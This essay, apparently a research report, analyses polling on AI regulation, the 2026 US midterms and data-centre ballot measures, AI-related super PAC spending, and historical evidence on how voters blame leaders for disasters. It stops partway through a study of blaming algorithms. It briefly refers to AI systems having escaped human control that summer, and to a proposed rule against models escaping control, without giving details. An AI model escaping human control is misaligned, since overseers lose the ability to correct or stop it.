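Polls do not clearly show that fear of AI rose sharply in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% seven months later. Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", so the two figures are not perfectly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge after the summer's escapes. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the September poll's margin of error. Fear was already widespread before the escapes, so it may have had less room to grow.

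Party differences are modest by American standards. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. The gap may be growing, however. In early summer, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. The pollsters used different methods, which could explain the wider gap, but Republicans may also have moved closer to Trump's position.

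In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

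Specific proposals get even more support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. When asked about rules written by the industry, 43% thought they would mainly benefit companies and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

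Americans agree much less on who should be in charge. A Fox News poll found voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with only 11% choosing the president. Neither party has a clear advantage, and about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither on AI. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue, the public was not confident that Democrats would do better.

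### An experiment in seven countries

Respondents to polls like these consider one thing at a time and can say that everything is important. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

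Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare, and a short account of AI's benefits and risks in that area came first. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The aim was either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
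- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

In this conjoint experiment, people picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both. Because the proposals' features varied at random, researchers can estimate how much each feature affected people's choices without asking about it directly.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. This 12-percentage-point gap was about four times the effect of either of the other features. It understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. Excluding those pairs implies that people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

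That is a clear majority, but far smaller than the 73% to 23% that Reuters/Ipsos found with a simple question. Careless answers, which push results towards an even split, explain little of the difference. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed. The difference more likely arose because the experiment asked about innovation in neutral terms and gave people other features to consider. The simple question also contrasted developing AI "safely and responsibly" with racing other countries, and few people want to choose an option that sounds irresponsible.

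The preference for safety held in all three areas of use but varied between countries. The second column of the table gives average agreement that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Support for regulation | Safety over innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
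| Britain | 5.54 | Among the strongest | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Among the strongest | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Among the strongest | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

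China had the highest support for regulation but the least certain preference for safety, so people who want the government to regulate AI may also want it to promote the technology. The Chinese result pointed towards safety, but a difference that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if people had no real preference, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The result met that threshold when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that made the sample more representative, so it is better read as weak support for safety than as none.

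People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference. People who combined high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation. If the finding holds, leaders could easily underestimate how much the public wants safety, because most of the people they work with belong to this group.

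Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. But the experiment did not measure how much these preferences affect votes.

### Whether people would accept a cost

Survey respondents can easily choose safety because they give up nothing by doing so, and many have probably never thought about what a safety rule would involve. If they have given the issue so little thought, support could collapse once companies start warning about lost jobs or a Chinese lead in AI.

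Some polls do mention a downside to regulation. Quinnipiac found large majority support for making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Gallup found that Americans preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed. Both results are weaker evidence of willingness to accept a downside than they seem, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast and so see slower development as a benefit. To test that willingness, a poll would have to name a downside that respondents want to avoid.

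Questions about falling behind China come closer to testing a real trade-off. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Quinnipiac found that 69% valued staying ahead of China. Yet when Fox News made voters choose, eight in ten wanted careful development and only two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll found much the same. So people want to win the race, but most rank it below safety when they have to choose. Even so, losing the race would be a future loss for the country, and respondents may doubt that careful development would cause it.

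Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from creating biological weapons or escaping human control. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred this policy to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the no-regulation option left all responsibility with users, which hardly anyone would want. Voters also preferred it to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. The second result is more informative because it shows that most of these voters wanted rules for advanced AI without wanting to stop it.

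None of the questions in these surveys involved giving up a personal benefit, such as a pay rise or cheaper medical care. The German research suggests that this could matter, because perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor of how favourably people saw AI, and risk counted for less. People also tend to think that technologies they find useful are safer. In the Annenberg survey, only 17% of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. If AI began to save people money or cure their illnesses, they might become less willing to accept strict rules, even if the chance of a disaster had not changed.

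## Whether concern about AI changes votes

There is little evidence so far that fear of AI decides elections. In the American midterms of November 2026, voters opposed data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them directly, but in each of three polls, no more than 3% of respondents named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Even so, many candidates moved towards the public's view, which suggests they thought ignoring it would lose them votes.

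### How a majority can lose to a minority

People usually have one vote for each office, so they have to weigh AI against prices, war, immigration and every other issue. A policy can therefore be popular but have little *salience*, or weight in their choice. Someone who wants strict AI rules may vote for a candidate who opposes them, because that candidate has the better plan for prices.

Suppose 1,000 people vote in an election. Of these, 700 want a strict safety rule for AI and 300 oppose it. Among the 700, only 2% care enough to choose a candidate on this issue alone, while 10% of the 300 do. A candidate who backs the rule gains 14 votes and loses 30, so it pays to side with the minority. More generally, backing the rule wins votes only if

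*m* × *s* > (1 − *m*) × *t*,

where *m* is the share of voters who want the rule, *s* is the share of them who vote on it, and *t* is the share of its opponents who vote on it. The balance can shift quickly. If 17 more people in the majority began to vote on the issue, backing the rule would gain 31 votes and still lose only 30.

Even the 14 votes may be an overestimate. Some of those people would have supported the candidate anyway, and if both candidates back the rule, it gives nobody a reason to switch.

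Few ordinary voters seem to strongly oppose AI regulation. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 13% of adults said slowing AI down would be bad. The committed opponents are mostly companies and donors, who have few votes but can spend money to influence voters.

### AI's rank among voters' concerns

Data centres were barely an issue in national politics before 2026. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) assumes that nobody would have called them a top issue in 2024, which is a plausible guess. In October 2026, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran topped Gallup's list of voters' priorities that month (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

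Other pollsters got very different answers, depending on how they asked. Most of the figures in the table come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Poll | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% | Reason |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | Most important issue in your vote | Data centres 3%, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
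| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, after the election | What drove your vote | AI 1%, last | Mills |
| NBC News exit poll | How much of a factor were AI and data centres in your vote for Congress? | Crucial 23%, major 33% | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | Same subject | Crucial for about 1 in 4 | Lundry |

The NBC exit poll let voters call every issue important, whereas a question about the single most important issue makes them choose, as voting does. In the poll, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, 89% said so about the cost of living, 74% about the war in Iran, 73% about immigration enforcement and 56% about AI and data centres, the lowest of the five. The average voter gave this answer for nearly four of the five issues.

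TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that second half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have preferred a low number, but that cannot explain a gap between two halves of the same sample. The 57% is almost the same as the 56% in NBC's exit poll, so a more careful question there might have produced a figure closer to a third.

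The most-important-issue question has the opposite fault of understating AI's influence, because an issue can affect a vote without being the voter's top concern. Someone who cares most about prices might see little difference between two candidates' economic plans and choose between them based on AI. The share of voters for whom AI made a difference is therefore probably above 3%, but none of these polls shows how far above.

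People can still want action on AI even when it isn't one of their main concerns. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after their victory, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new Congress could please most voters by following that advice, yet gain few new supporters.

### The votes on data centres

Local ballot measures gave the clearest results of the night. Lundry, who built a website to track them, counted 47 measures in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Other trackers counted 41 measures, with the same single loss for that side. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but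 about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings in November.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres, which seems to have mattered elsewhere too. The restrictive side averaged 81% on measures that were simply about whether people wanted data centres in their area, but 51% on measures that changed a planning procedure without mentioning data centres.

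These landslides are good evidence of what voters think, but poor evidence of how much the issue matters to them compared with others. A ballot measure covers one issue, so a voter can oppose a data centre without giving up anything on prices or immigration. The measures also appeared in places where residents were already fighting or fearing a project, and the people who voted on them were a tiny part of the national electorate, which exceeded 100 million in each of the previous two midterms.

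Opposition to data centres also grows the closer they are to voters' homes. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Gallup found similar local opposition nationwide in May, when seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

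### Electricity bills and catastrophe

Someone who votes against a data centre may not particularly fear AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23% said higher electricity bills were their main worry about data centres. Harm from AI and strain on the power grid tied for second at 15% each, and 13% chose water use. In Texas, 76% of voters told the University of Houston that they expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Lundry argues that the midterms were about the cost of living, and that data centres were a visible part of it that people could vote against.

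Concerns about data centres and about AI overlap. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he warned against treating complaints about bills and water as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. That is close to the feeling of lost control described in the research on risk, but far from expecting AI to kill people.

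Opposition to data centres and fear of dangerous AI call for largely different policies. Making data centres pay for their own power would satisfy many of their opponents, but it would not stop someone from using AI to design a pathogen, and a strict safety test for frontier models would not lower electricity bills. Leaders who respond only to concerns that visibly change votes would deal with the bills first.

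### Candidates who changed position

Trump defended data centres and dismissed warnings about AI during the campaign, but several Republican candidates did not follow him. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to "slow down development of AI" until the government could catch up, and called for a one-year moratorium on building data centres in the state. According to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026), the Democratic nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, told voters in response that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. Even when a candidate takes the popular position on AI, voters may still judge the promise by the candidate's party.

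In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted, a Republican, sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for their use of utilities. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, still ran advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown won by about five points.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of growing public resistance, but had not seen either governor's private polling. Shapiro won. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had gone further and promised to halt new approvals, so voters who cared about the issue had a reason to prefer her. But the same results would be likely if AI made no difference and voters were simply rejecting Republicans.

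Democrats also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Both states have many data centres.

### The groups that spent money on AI

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include Greg and Anna Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

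AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker with a lower total, $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million. By this count, the industry's critics outspent it, so its losses did not come despite an overall spending advantage.

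The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

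Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent money to defeat, came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was not a vote against regulation. The primary might have been a good test of AI's salience if the two leading candidates had disagreed about AI.

After the primaries, the industry's network became cautious. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

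Critics of the industry had a better record. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that Gage describes as AI populists, together targeted 11 candidates for defeat, and all 11 lost. But a group's record depends on which races it chooses to spend on. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, won all 74 of its races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 in which the result was in doubt. If the 11 defeated candidates were Republicans, the two groups' record would be less impressive, because Republicans were losing across the country that year.

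The best clue comes from comparing candidates of the same party. Most Republicans backed by either the AI safety network or the industry network lost, according to a tally of the closest races that Stan relayed from Fortune. If voters had been choosing based on AI, the Republicans backed by the safety network should have done noticeably better than those backed by the industry. The tally doesn't give separate win rates for the two groups, so there may still have been a smaller difference.

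If the industry's money moves few votes in a general election, a leader who loses that money by backing a safety rule should lose fewer votes than the size of the donations suggests. The money can still matter in primaries, where fewer people vote.

### Whether AI helped the Democrats win

Some commentators, including Talking Points Memo in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), attributed much of the Democratic victory to opposition to data centres. Reason, which supports data centres, also said that voters hostile to them had punished Trump's party. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were boosters.

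That count means little without a comparison to Republicans who kept equally close seats. Republicans in Congress were generally more favourable to data centres than Democrats, so most of those defeated would probably have been boosters even if nobody had voted on AI. The figure would be striking if only half of the survivors were boosters, but it would show nothing if 87% were.

Exit polls have the same problem. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had helped the party. In its poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. In an electorate with equal numbers of each, all voting for their own party, 58% of the opponents would vote Democratic even if data centres changed no votes. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed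 local data centres and voted Republican anyway, which is consistent with the issue having low salience.

Another exit poll, by Hart Research for the campaign group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in September. The difference may be because voters who have already chosen a party tend to prefer it on most issues, and because opposing a nearby building is simpler than regulating AI.

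High prices, the Iran war and Trump's unpopularity gave voters other reasons to reject Republicans, and the president's party has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War, in 1998 and 2002. Franzen found no single Democratic mandate on AI in the results. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) accepted in *AISN #85* that AI's effect on the congressional races was unclear, although the newsletter comes from a group that campaigns on AI safety and had good reason to claim a clear effect.

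Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason magazine suggested that this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to attack. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult seats were more willing to try a new issue, in which case the advertisements did not cause the weaker results.

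A better test would compare places within the same race. Suppose the Republican vote share fell by 9 points in precincts close to a proposed data centre and by 7 points in similar precincts elsewhere in the state. Data centres might explain about 2 points of the 9-point drop, which is enough to decide a close race but much less than the full drop. Researchers would also need to check that the vote had been shifting in the same direction in both sets of precincts before anyone proposed a data centre.

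Fear of catastrophe is not tied to particular places in this way, so it would need a different test. An experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's could offer people imaginary candidates instead of imaginary policies, and randomly vary each candidate's party, economic plans and positions on AI. If people rarely crossed party lines for the candidate with the stricter AI policy, the large majorities for safety would be unlikely to decide many elections. Interviewing the same voters several times during a real campaign would show whether any of them changed their votes.

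### Whether AI will dominate in 2028

Some people expect AI to matter far more in the next presidential election. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said in the Newsweek discussion that Mills reported, "I think we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles". The speed of the change in 2026 supports this. In about a year, data centres went from a minor local matter to something that governors and Senate candidates felt they had to address. Presidential primaries could also make AI more important, because voters can't use party to tell the candidates apart.

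But AI would have to become much more important to voters to dominate an election. When TrueDot asked voters what Washington should prioritise in 2027, 10% chose data centres, while 38% chose the economy and 27% chose grocery prices. Even if AI became more important, the parties might adopt similar policies, so it could change what both candidates promise without changing who wins. Supporters of both parties already oppose data centres, and a careful candidate in 2028 may do the same.

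AI would probably become important to voters fastest if it visibly took people's jobs or caused a disaster. Widespread layoffs would easily connect to voters' existing worries about money. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could make safety rules urgent for people who had never based a vote on them, but it would hurt the party in power only if those people blamed that party.

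## When voters blame a leader for a disaster

Voters sometimes punish leaders for disasters that no government caused, but the measured losses of votes are mostly small. A leader's response usually matters more than the damage, and a leader who responds well can gain votes. Most of the evidence comes from storms, floods and disease, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

### The shark attacks of 1916

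In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people on or near the coast of New Jersey. President Woodrow Wilson, a former governor of the state, was seeking re-election that November. No president can control sharks, so the attacks offered a way to test whether voters punish leaders for bad luck.

In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defended their earlier finding that New Jersey voters blamed Woodrow Wilson for the 1916 shark attacks. They compared the four counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state, allowing for Wilson's share of the vote in 1912 and for local party machines. Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the beach counties than the comparison predicted.

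Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, doubted that voters punish presidents for shark attacks. They compared records of all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 with county election results. The president's party did about 0.5 percentage points worse in counties where a fatal attack happened, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. They ran ten versions of the test, and six showed a loss and four a gain, none larger than one percentage point.

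They also repeated the New Jersey comparison in nearly 600 state elections with no shark attacks. A sound method should find a statistically significant gap between coastal and inland counties about 5% of the time by chance, but they found one 27% of the time. Coastal counties often vote differently from inland ones even without shark attacks, so something else could have caused the gap in New Jersey.

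Achen and Bartels replied that an ordinary shark attack has none of the features that made the 1916 attacks political. Beach resorts had 75% vacancy rates at the height of the season, the attacks made national news, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. In two other historical cases they had studied, people did not blame the incumbents and voters did not punish them.

This is a fair point, but it makes the finding hard to check, because hardly any other shark attack meets those conditions. The 27% figure remains a serious problem for a result that rests on about 20 counties in one election. Political scientists were still arguing about the case in *Beaches or Boarding* (2026).

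The two sides were partly asking different questions. Achen and Bartels wanted to know how many elections depend on events that politicians can't control, while Fowler and Hall measured how often one kind of event affects an election. A leader deciding on an AI safety rule needs to know how often leaders lose votes after a disaster that does serious harm and that people blame on the government. The evidence on shark attacks doesn't show this, but the dispute suggests that leaders lose few votes over harm they aren't blamed for.

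### Damage and response

Storms provide much more data. In *Make It Rain*, Gasper and Reeves studied American elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006, county by county, to find out whether voters react only to damage or also to what politicians do about it.

American law makes this unusually easy to study. After a bad storm, a governor can ask for federal help, and the president alone decides whether to declare a disaster and provide that help. Voters can therefore see, in principle, who asked for help and who refused it. The table shows the estimated change in the incumbent's share of the vote, in percentage points, after events in the six months before an election.

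| Event | President or president's party | Governor |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 of storm damage per 10,000 people | −0.25 | −1.3 |
| President grants a disaster declaration | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| President refuses the governor's request | −0.9 | +2.7 |

The model uses the logarithm of damage, so the effect grows slowly as damage increases. If a storm did a thousand times as much damage, or $20 million per 10,000 people, the president would lose about 0.4 points, less than half the loss from refusing aid. Governors gained when the president rejected their requests for aid, even though no money arrived, so voters seem to have noticed who had tried to help.

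However, presidents do not choose at random where to send aid. Gasper and Reeves cite evidence that presidents favour battleground states, and some of the places they refused aid may have been turning against them anyway. The results also describe counties rather than individual voters. Few people follow disaster declarations closely, so much of the effect may come from local newspapers and politicians who publicise a refusal.

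In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude*, Bechtel and Hainmueller found a much larger reward in Germany. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded, killing 21 people, forcing more than 30,000 from their homes and causing over €15 billion of damage. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats were behind in the polls for the national election on 22 September. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. Many people in the flooded areas received money before they voted.

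Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the change in the Social Democrats' vote share between 1998 and 2002 in flooded districts with the change in districts that stayed dry. The change was 7 points more favourable to the party in the flooded districts. Schröder's coalition won 306 seats and needed 302, so the flood may have kept the government in office. About a quarter of the gain remained in 2005, and none was detectable in 2009.

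Bechtel and Hainmueller regard this as close to the most gratitude a government can expect, because the aid was huge, came just before the election and had an obvious source. The aid also went to relief, and Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness.

Results from other disasters vary, and *Disasters and Elections* describes the research as contradictory. COVID-19 is the closest recent parallel to an engineered pathogen, but its effect on the 2020 American election is hard to measure because Trump's supporters tended to take fewer precautions, which could have raised case counts in places that favored him.

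IZA's *How was the U.S. presidential election affected by the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a study that tried to deal with this problem. It reports an average additional fall of 0.13 points in Trump's vote share. A companion summary, IZA World of Labor's *How was the US presidential election affected by the Covid-19 pandemic*, says the comparison is between counties whose case rates differed by 100 per 10,000 people. It also reports that with 5% fewer cases Trump would have won Arizona, Georgia, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election.

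These figures are hard to reconcile. The country had recorded roughly 280 cases per 10,000 people by election day, so a 5% reduction would mean about 14 fewer cases per 10,000. At 0.13 points per 100 cases, that would have gained Trump about 0.02 points, and he lost Pennsylvania by more than one point. The claim about the four states must rest on a much larger estimate, and it deserves more caution than the headline suggests.

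On the other hand, comparing counties could miss most of the damage to Trump. If the pandemic turned voters against him regardless of how many cases their own county had, the gap between counties would be small even if he lost many votes nationally. The same would be true of an AI disaster that blacked out one region but frightened the whole country.

### Bad luck or evidence of competence

Achen and Bartels call it "blind retrospection" when voters punish a leader for something outside the leader's control. If they are right that voters do this blindly, luck partly decides elections. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that a rational voter might do the same, because a disaster lets voters learn about the incumbent.

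For example, suppose voters think the president has a 60% chance of being competent and the challenger has a 50% chance. In quiet times they learn nothing new and keep the president. If a disaster strikes, a competent president would handle it well 80% of the time, and an incompetent one 30% of the time.

If the president handles it badly, voters should lower their estimate of the president's competence from 60% to 30%:

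(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.3.

Voters now prefer the challenger. The chance of a bad response was 40%, so the disaster raised the president's chance of losing from zero to 40%, although nobody blamed the president for causing it.

A disaster can also help a leader who is behind win. If voters start with only 40% confidence in the president, the president will lose without a disaster. If one happens, the president has an even chance of responding well, which would raise voters' confidence to 64%, enough to win. Schröder's recovery in 2002 fits this pattern, though voters' gratitude for the relief money would also explain it.

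The evidence from storms does not settle the dispute. Voters reacted more to what politicians did than to the damage, as the competence theory predicts, but they also punished politicians for the damage itself. That punishment could be blind anger or a reasonable judgement that a well-run state would have suffered less.

A leader has reason to fear a disaster under either theory. If voters punish bad luck, only preventing the disaster will protect the leader politically, but if they judge competence, preparing for it and handling it well will help too. Voters know very little about how well their leaders manage AI, so a first AI disaster could change their opinion more than another storm would.

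### When an attack helps a leader

A *rally effect* is a short-lived rise in a leader's approval after an attack or crisis. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, about half of Americans approved of President George W. Bush. Within two weeks, 90% did, the highest approval rating Gallup had recorded. Most of the gain had disappeared by early 2003, but it lasted long enough to help Bush's party in the 2002 midterms.

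Political scientists have two main explanations for why voters rally behind a leader after a foreign attack. The attack may make people feel more patriotic, and so more supportive of the leader as a symbol of the country. Or opposition politicians may stop criticising the leader for a while, so voters hear only support. Both explanations applied in the United States after the attacks of September 2001.

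They mostly did not apply in Spain. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The conservative government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and kept blaming it as evidence pointed to Islamist extremists. The government had supported the invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards opposed, so many people saw an Islamist attack as a consequence of its policy. Protesters accused ministers of hiding the truth. The Socialists won the election after trailing in most polls.

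The election came so soon after the bombings that the opposition had little time to stop criticizing the government, and the government had no time to recover from its mistake. It is hard to tell how many votes the attack itself, the war in Iraq and the false accusation each changed. But the case suggests that a leader loses the benefit of a rally if voters can connect the attack to one of the leader's decisions, or catch the government misleading them about the attack.

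The chance of a rally weakens the incentive to prevent disasters. The formula in the first section assumed that voters either blame the leader, with probability *a* and at a cost of *L*, or do nothing. Suppose that when they don't blame the leader, the leader gains *G* from a rally or a good response. The expected loss from a disaster is then

*a* × *L* − (1 − *a*) × *G*.

If *a* is 50%, *L* is 4 points and *G* is 2 points, the leader's expected loss is 1 point. Without the possible gain, it would be 2 points, so the possible gain halves the leader's electoral incentive to prevent the disaster. If *G* were also 4 points, that incentive would disappear. Leaders have other reasons to prevent mass deaths, and few could be confident in advance that voters would rally behind them.

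### How voters decide who was responsible

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, city, state and federal governments all responded badly. Bush received most of the blame, according to *Blame Management* (2010). There was no foreign enemy to blame instead, as there had been in 2001. *Political Floodwaters*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, had observed that Bush came out of September 2001 "immensely strengthened" and wrongly predicted that he would escape Katrina too.

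When several officials share responsibility, voters may not know whom to punish. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the mayor did no worse at the polls in flooded precincts than in dry ones. In a study that Gasper and Reeves cite, one resident told interviewers that some people thought the mayor was supposed to build better levees and others thought the federal government was.

Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested how people assign blame for a disaster. In May 2006 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults about Hurricane Katrina, according to START, a research consortium that studies terrorism. Each person ranked seven officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage. Some people saw the officials' party affiliations, some saw their job titles, and some saw both.

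Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party, while job titles led them to judge officials more by their duties and shifted Republicans' and Democrats' judgments in the same direction. The effect of job titles is mildly encouraging, but in a real crisis almost everyone knows the president's party, and far fewer people know which agency tests AI models. *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* (Healy, Kuo and Malhotra, 2014) argues that party labels are a useful guide to policies but more likely to mislead people about who failed in a crisis.

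Election results show a similar bias. *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, covers elections from 1972 to 2004. In counties that leaned towards the president's party, its candidates did no worse after a disaster. They lost votes in disaster-hit counties already safe for the other party. Many of those lost votes would not have changed who won the state, so a disaster could make a president less popular without putting the presidency at much risk, unless the counties where they lost votes were in a closely divided state.

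Voters can see a disaster as a leader's failure rather than a misfortune if there were earlier warnings. Bush tried to deflect blame for Katrina by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the levees breaking, and by pointing to failures by state and city officials. *Blame Management* concludes that this made things worse. In a March 2006 report quoted in SourceWatch's *George W. Bush*, the Associated Press described footage and transcripts of official briefings showing that federal officials had anticipated the tragedy.

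But a warning doesn't always do this much harm. In April 2004 the White House released an intelligence briefing from August 2001 titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Bush won re-election seven months later. The briefing gave no date or target, and by then voters had had more than two years to judge Bush's response to the September 11 attacks. A warning is probably most dangerous to a leader if it was specific, the government could have acted on it, and it comes out while people are still angry.

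### When a machine made the decision

After an AI disaster, people could also blame the AI itself. In 2017 the German airline Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a jump in fares after its main domestic rival went bankrupt. The head of the competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether they can. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would decide if another participant received a bonus. For about half of them, the substitute was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

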